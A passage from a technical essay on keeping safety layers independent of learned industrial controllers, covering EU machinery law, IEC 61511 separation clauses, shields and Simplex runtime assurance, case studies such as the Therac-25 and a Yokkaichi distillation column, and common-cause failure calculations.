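For machinery sold in the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive and, as adopted, applies from 20 January 2027. It does not ban learned safety functions, but manufacturers need an independent conformity assessment body to certify safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. For machinery with a built-in system, the requirement applies only to that system.

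The regulation also restricts what self-evolving control systems may do. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these records last for a year.

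Of the four components, the camera network is the most obvious candidate for these rules, though it is arguable whether it counts as self-evolving. The term plainly fits a network that keeps learning in the factory, but it may not fit one that stopped learning before sale, because that network's behavior no longer changes. A manufacturer who applied the term only to networks that keep learning would avoid the independent assessment for the type of component that TR 5469 treats as hardest to check. That would be a strange result, so the cautious course is to assume that the rule applies.

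The classification also matters under the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, including machinery law, and the product needs independent assessment. The duties for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2027. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on continuous compliance, cites the Omnibus from the Official Journal for July. Manufacturers need to consult the amended text for the current dates and for which requirements now fall under the Act and which under the Machinery Regulation.

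### Hazards that only a learned component can detect

Keeping learned components out of the safety layer can leave people unprotected when nothing else can detect the hazard. A pressure transmitter measures what threatens a reactor, but no comparable instrument measures the presence of a person. A laser scanner can stop a robot when any object enters its area, but it will also stop the robot for a pallet, and on a vehicle in a crowded yard it might hardly ever let the machine move. If the safety layer can't use learned perception, the owner has to rely on a fence, a human lookout or nothing. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller may be unable to handle image data reliably. Even a learned detector that missed one person in 100 could prevent most of the injuries that would happen without it.

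The objection is that good performance is not enough to support an integrity claim. Although the rate of systematic failures is unknown, IEC's draft of Part 1 lets a company claim that a function meets its target if the company has followed all the standard's requirements. Those requirements depend on a statement of what the function must do and evidence that it does so. TR 5469 lists the lack of a specification in advance and the limits of test coverage among the problems of verifying AI. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera in every posture, kind of clothing and light. The training images have to serve as the specification instead, and the network may fail in any situation they leave out.

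How thoroughly a shield can be tested depends on how much data it reads. Suppose the reactor's neural shield reads temperature, pressure and level, each to one part in 1,000. It has a billion possible inputs for a given valve command, and a computer that checks a million a second can test them all in 17 minutes. If the shield also uses the previous value of each reading, to see which way the process is moving, the same computer would need about 32,000 years. For a greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels, the number of possible inputs has more than 24,000 digits. Mathematical methods can sometimes verify whole ranges of inputs at once, but they need a specification to verify against, which the reactor's shield has and the camera network lacks.

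Statistical testing could replace full coverage, but it would need many trials. Suppose people approach the robot 100 times a day and the function has to meet SIL 2, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. If every missed approach counts as a dangerous failure, the network may miss at most one approach in about 4.2 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 12.5 million approaches without a miss. These approaches would also have to be representative of those in the factory where the robot will work. Several images of the same approach don't count as separate trials because they are so similar.

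*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents three designs from the draft of TR 5469 for making AI safer. A conventional backup can take over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. A supervisor can restrict the AI to a safe subset of actions, which is what a shield does. If neither a backup nor safe limits exist, the designers need several learned components that vote. This may be the case for the camera network. Egawa and Mariani recommend that the voting components differ in training data, labelling rules, sensors and development teams, although networks that differ in all these ways can still make the same errors.

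Another arrangement avoids much of the dispute by letting the learned component add stops but never cancel one. A scanner could stop the robot whenever anything came within two metres, while the network used cameras to detect people over a larger area and stop the robot earlier. If the network missed somebody, the scanner would still stop the robot. This works only while the plant leaves the rest of the protection unchanged. If the plant speeds up the robot because the cameras cover a larger area, two metres may no longer be enough for it to stop, and the network becomes an A1 component that somebody has to justify.

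The plant has little reason to do that work for the reactor, because the trip already detects the hazard with an ordinary transmitter. A neural shield might save some batches by intervening more gently, but the plant can get that benefit without crediting the shield in its hazard analysis.

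## Separating the safety layer from the controller

The reactor's trip shares little with the policy except the steam pipe. IEC 61511 allows less separation than this. A plant may share equipment between control and protection if an analysis shows that a control failure cannot defeat the protection, or that the risk from sharing is acceptably low.

### Four clauses on independence

Clause 11.2.4 applies when a plant doesn't intend to qualify its control system as safety equipment, which is the ordinary case. The 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards requires this control system to be independent enough that it doesn't compromise the integrity of the safety instrumented system (SIS). Notes to the clause allow the two systems to exchange operating information. They also allow the control system to use SIS devices if the plant can show that a control failure would not compromise the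 safety functions.

Clause 11.2.2 covers a SIS that also performs non-safety functions. Any hardware or software that could harm a safety function, in normal operation or after a fault, counts as part of the SIS and has to meet the highest SIL of any function in it. If the company ran the policy on the trip's logic solver, it would have to treat the policy as SIL 2 software or prove that the policy could not interfere with the safety functions. The proof would have to cover both failures of the non-safety functions and programming access to their software. The access condition is easy to overlook with a learned policy, which engineers may reload every few weeks.

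Clause 11.2.10, which covers single devices, forbids a plant from using part of a safety function for control if a failure of that part would upset the control and so create a demand on the same safety function. The exception is again an analysis that finds the overall risk acceptable. Under the standard's companion guidance, *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003), the plant multiplies the device's dangerous failure rate by the PFD of the other independent layers and compares the result with the company's limit. The trip is not counted among these layers because it has failed along with the device. If the reactor's policy and trip shared one transmitter, the result would be about nine times the limit.

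Clause 11.2.9, the most general of the four, requires designers to consider every dependence between the SIS and the control system, and between the SIS and the other protection layers, such as the reactor's relief valve.

Clause 11.2 keeps its number and title in IEC's contents list for the 2016 edition, but its wording may differ. European plants should use the newer text because CENELEC's *EN 61511-1* (2017) set April 2020 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards.

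### Sensors, valves, logic and wiring

The guidance gives several reasons for keeping the systems apart. If a valve that serves both systems fails, it is not available for the shutdown. Engineers want to change the control system without going through safety procedures. Assessors find a separate SIS easier to validate, and a plant that combines the two may have to restrict who can program the control system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) adds that separation protects against cyber attack and reduces the amount of analysis. A plant may share equipment if it can prove that the sharing is harmless, but installing a second transmitter often costs less than producing that proof.

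The guidance names four places to separate: field sensors, final elements, the logic solver and the wiring.

Its example of a shared sensor is a tank where one level sensor serves both the control system, which regulates the level through a valve, and a trip that should act when the level is too high. If the sensor fails and reads low, the control system opens the valve and the level rises. The trip receives the same low reading and does nothing. The trip's PFD does not cover this case, because it describes the chance that the trip is broken when an unrelated demand arrives, and here the sensor fault that disables the trip also causes the demand.

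Sensor diagnostics could in principle catch the fault in time, but according to the guidance, this is difficult even for SIL 1. For SIL 2 and above, a plant will normally need separate sensors.

The safety and control systems can share readings even when they have separate sensors. The trip's transmitter can send a copy of its signal to the control system through an isolator, which stops electrical faults from travelling back. If the copy and the control system's own reading drift apart, staff can investigate long before the next proof test. A plant with three safety transmitters can also let the control system use the middle reading, so that one bad transmitter doesn't create a demand on the trip. The reactor's policy could use either arrangement. It should not rely on the trip's only transmitter as its sole source of pressure readings, because a single fault could then give both the policy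 and the trip a wrong reading, as in the tank example.

Sharing a valve between the policy and the trip causes similar trouble. If the reactor had only one steam valve, the policy's command would go to a positioner, which sets the opening by adjusting the air pressure on the valve's actuator. The trip would use a small solenoid valve between the positioner and the actuator to release the air, and a spring would then close the steam valve whatever the policy had commanded. Under the guidance, a plant that shares a valve in this way should have an override of this kind. However, the override can't close a valve that is stuck open, and the stuck valve may be the reason the reactor is overheating.

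For the logic solver, the plant can choose identical separation, which uses the same technology for control and safety, or diverse separation, which uses different technologies. Two identical controllers protect against random faults, since both are unlikely to break at once, but they may contain the same software error. Diverse controllers are less likely to share an error, but technicians have to learn two kinds of equipment, and they make more mistakes with equipment they don't know. The guidance accepts identical separation up to SIL 3 if the designers address the common causes of failure.

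Wiring matters most for a trip that needs power to act, because a broken wire disables it and people may not notice. The guidance therefore suggests separate cables and junction boxes for these circuits. The reactor's trip instead cuts power to close the valve, so a broken wire shuts off the steam and makes the fault obvious.

### From the air gap to the shared controller

Process plants once bought their control and safety systems from different suppliers and left them unconnected. Many no longer do. The 61508 Association describes four architectures for the logic solvers:

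| Architecture | Logic solvers | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air-gapped | Separate, often from different suppliers | None |
| Interfaced | Separate | A simple data link |
| Integrated | Separate | A common network, and sometimes one engineering workstation for both |
| Common | One for both jobs, sometimes with separate processors inside | Internal |

In 2017, the 61508 Association called the air gap between control and safety systems a legacy concept. Integrated systems were becoming more common, but only a few plants ran control and safety on one logic solver.

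Integrating the control and safety systems has several advantages. When the two come from different suppliers, their designers have probably made different mistakes, but nobody has to check this. A supplier that sells both as one package has to address shared faults openly, typically by using different hardware and software in each, and an outside body certifies the result. Operators also get one set of screens, and a common controller can have more extensive self-diagnosis.

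Much of the case against combining the control and safety systems concerns people. With one supplier and one workstation, the same team may well engineer, modify and maintain both systems, so one misunderstanding can end up in both. The Association recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers. Every added connection is also a route for an attacker. In a common controller, the control and safety programs may run on the same processor, which makes it harder to demonstrate that they are independent.

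A learned policy makes integration more tempting because it needs a lot of data, some of which the safety system already has. It also makes integration riskier, because its developers want to update it often and the supplier's certificate covers the controller and its system software but not a policy that the company loads later. For the reactor, the interfaced design seems a sensible compromise, with a one-way link that carries readings out of the trip.

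### How machine builders do it

Machine builders treat protection as part of the control system, so ISO 13849-1 starts from how reliable each safety function must be, expressed as a performance level from a to e. Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the same band as SIL 2, and level e corresponds to the SIL 3 band.

The standard also classifies circuits by their structure. In category 3, no single fault may cause the loss of the safety function, and builders usually achieve this with two channels. On the press from the first section, the guard would have two switches instead of one. Each switch would feed its own channel of a safety relay, and each channel would control its own contactor. The contactors would be wired in series, so either one could cut power to the ram. The relay also compares the channels and prevents a restart if they differ.

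The second channel keeps the press safe after a part breaks. It doesn't protect against a design error that both channels share, or stop the press's ordinary program from interfering with the safety circuit. The builder has to prevent that interference separately, usually by making sure the program can't close a contactor that the relay has opened.

Industrial robots, whose safety standard, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025, are the closest precedent in machinery for a shield. A robot's motion controller calculates where the arm should go next. A safety controller, often in the same cabinet, monitors the arm's actual speed and cuts power to the drives if that speed exceeds a limit. The limit is 250 millimetres a second in the manual mode in which a person may stand next to the arm to teach it a task. If a program commands two metres a second in this mode, the safety controller stops the arm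 before it reaches that speed.

A company could replace the motion program with a learned policy and leave this limit as it was. The safety controller measures the resulting motion, so it doesn't need to predict what the policy will do or judge whether a command is sensible. A slow arm can still trap a hand against a fixture, though, so a robot also needs other safety functions.

### The Therac-25

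The best-documented case of a manufacturer removing this kind of separation is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed its history from lawsuits and government records. Only 11 of the machines were in use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French partner. Both were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience. They could work without it, and they kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start, and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware protection because the software could do the monitoring. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ that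 the computer would select the wrong mode, but did not justify the number.

In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then noticed the mistake and quickly corrected it. The software was taking about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a change made during that time reached only part of the program. The turntable, which puts equipment in the beam's path, moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its settings for X-rays, which need a far stronger current. The patient should have received 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across.

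The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of only 6 units out of the 202 requested. Its dose sensors had saturated in the intense beam and read low, much like the level sensor in the overfilled tank. The operator, used to frequent harmless stops, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Three weeks later, the same sequence of keystrokes injured a second patient at the same centre, and both men later died.

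The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to unusual ways of editing the prescription, which triggered the error. Leveson and Turner write that nobody was hurt because independent circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on when the error occurred.

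This is close to a controlled comparison, since both machines had the same error and only one had independent protection, though they also differed in other ways. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming the accidents on a single cause. AECL had tested the software poorly, and it told hospitals that overdoses were impossible after other hospitals had reported them. But better testing would have had to find each error in advance, while the Therac-20's circuits stopped the beam even though nobody knew the error existed.

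After a different software error caused another overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. AECL then added a hardware interlock on the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Designers have since tended to remove them anyway. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

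A company that installed a shield would be repeating AECL's decision only if it removed the reactor's trip because it had the shield.

### A separation check for shields

The rules for plants and machines can be turned into a check with seven parts:

| Part | The shield passes if |
| --- | --- |
| State estimate | A wrong reading that misleads the policy does not also mislead the shield |
| Processor | A crash of the policy's computer leaves the shield running or takes the process to its safe state |
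| Path to the actuator | The shield can still act when the policy's valve or signal line has failed |
| Write access | Neither the policy nor the people who retrain it can alter the shield |
| Training data | The data that shaped the policy did not also shape the shield |
| Environment model | The shield's model does not come from the simulator that trained the policy |
| Authors | Different people specified and checked the shield |

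The top four rows follow almost directly from the clauses on independence. The other three go further, because the 2003 text wasn't written for learned controllers. They still have a basis in the guidance's warning that two safety systems may fail together if engineers designed both from the same functional specification. A training simulator is in effect part of the policy's specification. If it leaves out the heat stored in the reactor's jacket, the policy will learn to heat for too long, and a shield computed from the same simulator will allow it.

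A shield that fails a row can still be useful, but the failure shows which faults it can't protect against and another layer has to cover. A shield that fails only the authors row may still be very good, but one that fails the state estimate row gives no protection against a drifting transmitter, however carefully its designers verified the rest.

### A typical shield

The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2017 does well on the lower half of the table. Its designers use no training data, and the learning process cannot change it.

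The shield has no independent estimate of the state. It reads a simplified label of the same state that the policy observes; for the water tank, the label gives the range that contains the level. In the reactor, if the policy's pressure transmitter drifted low, the policy would add heat, and the shield would look up the same low pressure and permit it. The shield also lacks a separate path to the actuator, since it shares the policy's valve. Whether it has its own processor depends on the installation, but in practice a shield is often a few functions in the same program as the policy. That is less separation than in the Association's common architecture, where the safety code at least has its own protected place in the controller.

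The algorithm that computes the shield counts any behaviour outside the environment model as a win for the agent in its game against the environment. This is mathematically reasonable, since no shield can be correct when its assumptions are broken. In a plant, however, the guarantee lapses as soon as the process does something the model excludes. Concentrated feed would void the guarantee of the reactor's shield in this way. The trip needs no model while it runs, although an engineer still has to set its limit low enough.

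The company could fix these failures individually by giving the shield its own transmitter, moving it to a separate safety controller, connecting it to the second steam valve, and asking a different team to build the model. The shield would then be a trip with a more elaborate rule for when to act, and the company would have to qualify it like any other safety instrumented function (SIF).

### Simplex

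Control engineers had a design for supervising untrusted controllers well before shields for reinforcement learning existed. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the plant. A decision module monitors the plant's state and switches to a simple, verified safety controller when the plant is about to leave its safe region. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). According to Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation supervised by Sha, the combination keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one. Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for Simplex and similar designs.

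*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a single predefined manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up. It can be this simple because it doesn't have to fly the mission well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, and the runtime mechanism controls whether they take effect.

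This separation can fully protect the system against errors in the policy itself. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proves that the system stays safe whatever the complex controller outputs, even if its policy is badly trained or hostile. The proof assumes that the system starts with a command sequence that is safe forever, and that the decision module accepts a new sequence only if it is also safe forever.

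Simplex has the same weak points as a shield. In the usual design, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes it, the complex controller and the safety controller receive the same sensor data, so a false reading can mislead both. They also act through the same actuators. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the decision module, nothing protects the plant. By contrast, the reactor's trip would close its valve if its logic solver lost power.

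The decision module usually needs a model of the plant too. One popular rule simulates the next few seconds under the complex controller and lets it continue if nothing unsafe happens. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with counterexamples that this rule does not guarantee safety. The plant may still be in a safe state at the switch but have too much momentum for the safety controller to keep it safe. The module has to switch while recovery is still possible, and designers typically use a model of the plant to work out which states allow recovery.

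*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor in the two paths, because simple duplication is still vulnerable to the correlated faults that are common in learned components. The standard makes the same argument for diverse separation, but the paper starts from software. A reactor designer could follow it by having the policy use temperature readings and the safety controller use pressure readings.

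### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Two companies have described learned controllers in industrial use in enough detail to apply the check to them. One of these controllers is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level and use as much waste heat as possible, which conventional control had not managed to do. The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement learning policy to take over, and Yokogawa (2022) reported that the policy ran the column for 35 days without a break.

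The developers built a simulator from the plant's design information, trained the policy on it, and checked the result against past operating data. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (Control Global, 2026) reports that operators then entered the policy's recommendations by hand for six months before the policy moved the valves itself. Yokogawa (2023) announced the policy's formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. The Control Global article, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports steam savings of about 40% and more than four years of operation without problems from the model.

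The company kept the existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems active, and put rule-based limits on the policy's actions. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the AI was "never the only safety barrier". This arrangement almost automatically meets the criteria in the rows on training data, environment model and authors, because engineers designed the interlocks before the policy existed and so could not have copied an error from its simulator.

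The upper rows are harder to settle because "existing interlocks" covers more than one kind of equipment. Yokogawa's control system has its own interlocking functions and also works alongside separate safety instrumented systems and emergency shutdown devices. An interlock inside the control system may share a processor and instruments with the controls, so it has the limits of any control-system layer. The separate systems don't have those limits. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they had no worries about the AI because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could stop the AI and go back to normal control (Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*). The faults that the instrumentation covers depend on its wiring and transmitters, which the published descriptions omit.

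Old interlocks also have a drawback, because their designers assumed that people would adjust the two valves every 15 minutes. In the 35-day test, operators phoned to ask whether they should stop the AI because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nothing went wrong, but a hazard analysis that assumed human habits may not cover what a policy does, even if the protection is completely separate. Somebody should repeat the analysis before the policy takes over.

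### Cooling Google's data centres

The other deployment, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), cools Google's data centres using a system that runs in the cloud. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system picks the action that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks that action against its own constraints before carrying it out. Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30% after some months.

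Outsiders disagree about whether to call this controller reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be predictive control, in which a program uses a model to compare possible actions. The distinction matters little for separating the safety layer from the controller, because the controller's behaviour comes from training either way.

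Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, at least one of which depends on the AI it is meant to check. It discards any action in which the AI has low confidence. This is useful, but the AI estimates its own confidence, so a confident mistake gets through. The constraints in the cloud may have a similar weakness. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes the use of an algorithm similar to Google's in commercial buildings. The algorithm could enforce limits on its own actions exactly. Limits on future sensor readings, such as a maximum temperature, held only if the learned prediction model was correct, so checking an action against them depended on the same kind of prediction as choosing it.

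The local control system is much better separated. It runs on different equipment in a different place and applies its own limits to everything it receives from the cloud. If the AI breaks the safety constraints, the system falls back to a neutral state, and conventional rules can take over the cooling. A software fault in the cloud should therefore not disable the local check. Retraining the model shouldn't disable it either, as long as the people who retrain it can't edit the local limits.

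The local system fails the independence test on the path to the actuator because it both checks the commands and carries them out. It is a control system with good limits rather than a separate trip. That may be enough for a building full of servers, where a failure usually means lost equipment and interrupted service. On the reactor, the same arrangement would count as a control-system layer, credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and the plant would still need the trip.

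## Finding and counting causes that disable both

Two devices in separate boxes can still fail for the same reason. If the reactor had two pressure transmitters, frost could block the pipes leading to both, or a technician could calibrate both with the same faulty gauge. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Separate equipment removes some of these causes, but the plant's engineers still have to look for the others and estimate how often they will occur.

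### The beta factor

Suppose a plant has two trip channels, either of which can shut off the steam. Each has 0.02 dangerous failures a year, and technicians test both once a year. One channel alone has a PFD of 0.01, by the formula λT/2.

It is tempting to square this and get 0.0001 for the pair. The correct figure for independent channels is slightly higher, because both are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test. At a time t after the last test, the chance that both have failed is about (λt)². Averaged over the whole interval, this gives:

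PFD ≈ (λT)² / 3 = 0.0004 / 3 = 0.00013

The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that strike the other channel at the same time. Against these failures the pair is no better than a single channel, so they follow the single-channel formula. The rest follow the formula for two:

PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λT]² / 3 + βλT / 2

With a beta of 10%, the two terms are 0.00011 and 0.001, and the PFD is 0.0011. That is about eight times the independent figure, and 90% of it comes from shared causes. A third channel of the same kind would remove most of the first term and leave the second unchanged. Halving beta would reduce the total to about 0.0006.

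Beta is very hard to measure. In this example, a joint failure happens about once in 500 years, so no single plant has enough of them to estimate beta. Engineers usually rely on pooled industry data, or on checklists that score how well the designers have separated the channels.

### When one failure causes the demand and disables the trip

Beta applies to two channels that do the same job. A shared cause is more harmful when it affects both the control system and the trip, because one event then creates the demand and removes the protection, as with the shared level sensor described earlier.

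The reactor has 0.1 control failures and 0.1 deliveries of concentrated feed a year. With a trip PFD of 0.005 and a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, the vessel bursts exactly as often as the company tolerates, 0.00001 times a year. Now suppose that a tenth of the control failures also disable the trip:

- shared cause: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year
- all other demands: 0.19 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0000095 a year

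The total is about 11 times the tolerable frequency. Concentrated feed could disable the trip too, by leaving deposits that plug its pressure connection. If that also happened one time in ten, the trip would be disabled in a tenth of all demands, and the vessel would burst about 21 times as often as the company tolerates.

Testing the trip more often would hardly help. Even if the trip never failed for any other reason, at most one control failure in 100 could be allowed to disable it. If one in 200 does, the shared cause uses up half of the tolerable frequency. The trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) for all other demands must then fall to 0.0025, and the plant must test it every 51 days instead of every 100.

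### Looking for shared causes

The guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards recommends a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. They check whether any single event can disable two protection layers, or the control system and a protection layer. If they find one, they should preferably change the design, for example by using different equipment or moving the equipment further apart. Otherwise they have to include the event in the risk calculation. According to the guidance, common causes may account for most of the risk at SIL 3 and above.

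Using different technologies for control and safety helps protect against design errors, which is especially important at SIL 3 and SIL 4, according to the guidance. But diversity only helps against causes that affect the two technologies differently. According to the same guidance, two sensors from different makers may be of limited value if both connect to the process in the same way.

The table applies this to the reactor. The policy reads pressure from its own transmitter, and each column shows a different choice of sensor for the trip.

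| What goes wrong | Identical pressure transmitter | Pressure transmitter from another maker, connected the same way | Temperature sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The electronics in the policy's transmitter break | Trip works | Trip works | Trip works |
| The transmitter's software contains an error | Both may fail | Trip probably works | Trip probably works |
| Deposits plug the pressure connections | Both may fail | Both may fail | Trip works |
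| A technician calibrates with a faulty pressure gauge | Both may fail | Both may fail | Trip works |
| The designers used wrong data about the reaction | Both may fail | Both may fail | Both may fail |

The temperature sensor shares the fewest causes of failure, but it is useful only if the temperature rises early enough to warn of excess pressure. According to the guidance, combining a pressure trip with a level trip raises a similar problem, because the vessel may already have exceeded its pressure limit by the time the level is high.

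A shared cause can also lie in the logic that connects two systems. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a 2005 Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer pumps, and the one that seemed healthier sent the commands, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed that device's alarm unless both pump computers had failed. Although the monitor was independent hardware, one mistake about what counted as a healthy computer disabled both the fuel transfer and the warning.

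### Why two risk reductions do not multiply

The guidance gives an example of a calculation that plants should avoid. A well-built safety system has three transmitters and three logic solvers, with a two-out-of-three vote in each group, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. Its PFD is 0.000305, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 3,300. Multiplying the factors for two such systems, as if they failed independently, gives a combined risk reduction factor of more than 10 million.

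The guidance calls that result incorrect. The two systems use similar technology, and the same people may program, install and maintain them. Lightning, corrosion or frozen air lines could disable both.

According to the guidance, a more feasible choice is a much cruder second system with a single switch, relay logic and a single valve. Its PFD is 0.0077, so it reduces risk by a factor of only 130. Multiplying the two systems' factors gives about 430,000, but the guidance says the real figure should be somewhat lower because even these two systems may share some causes of failure.

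A less reliable second system can give more protection than a more reliable one if it shares fewer causes of failure with the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of the first system's failures would also disable an identical copy, but only 0.5% would disable the relay system. The combined risk reduction factor is about 65,000 with the copy and about 260,000 with the relay system, even though the relay system alone fails 25 times as often as the copy.

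### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Software engineers have tried to get the same benefit by having several people write the same program separately and combining the results by vote. This method, N-version programming, depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

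Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss them with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a program that had already been tested on several million.

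Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the tests, when their individual failure rates would lead to about 126 such tests if they failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One pair failed together 325 times, when about two would be expected if they failed independently. The programs in that pair came from different universities, so shared teachers do not explain the result.

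About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed this on a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear.

The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the method was less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, and they did not consider it useless.

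Later theory explains the result by assuming that some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the rest. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million, but they fail together on one in 10,000. For the reactor, concentrated feed may be a hard demand for both the policy and the shield.

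Testing cannot easily rule out a cause that disables both systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

### A complex channel beside a simple one

Multiplication is legitimate in one arrangement. Littlewood helped assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of errors. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that its design may contain no errors.

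Littlewood and Rushby describe the complex channel, A, by the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand, pA. They describe the simple channel, B, by the chance that it is imperfect, pB. B is imperfect if there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Leaving hardware breakdowns aside, they prove that:

chance that both fail on a demand ≤ pA × pB

Both channels can fail on a demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. B's imperfection does not make A more likely to fail on a particular demand, because B is either perfect or imperfect whichever demand arrives. They can therefore multiply A's probability of failure by B's probability of imperfection. Multiplying by B's probability of failure instead would bring back the problem of hard demands, which make both channels more likely to fail.

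The rule applies only if B is simple enough that it might be perfect. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, restates this condition. A proof that B meets its specification is strong evidence that B is perfect but does not guarantee it, since the specification may be wrong.

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the hazard, and may then trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both channels:

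chance that both fail on a demand ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They consider 0.00001 a plausible value for C, with 0.001 for pA and 0.01 for pB. The probability that both channels fail is then about 0.00002, and C accounts for half of it. Improving the channels cannot bring that total below C, and in Britain's nuclear sector the recommended minimum for any claimed probability of common-cause failure is 0.00001.

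### What the rule means for a shield

A shield is closer to another arrangement in the same paper, in which A runs the process continuously and B is a simple monitor. A now has a failure rate, F, instead of a failure probability. A separate term, M, covers failures of the mechanisms that both use, such as sensors:

rate of failures that the monitor misses ≤ M + F × pB

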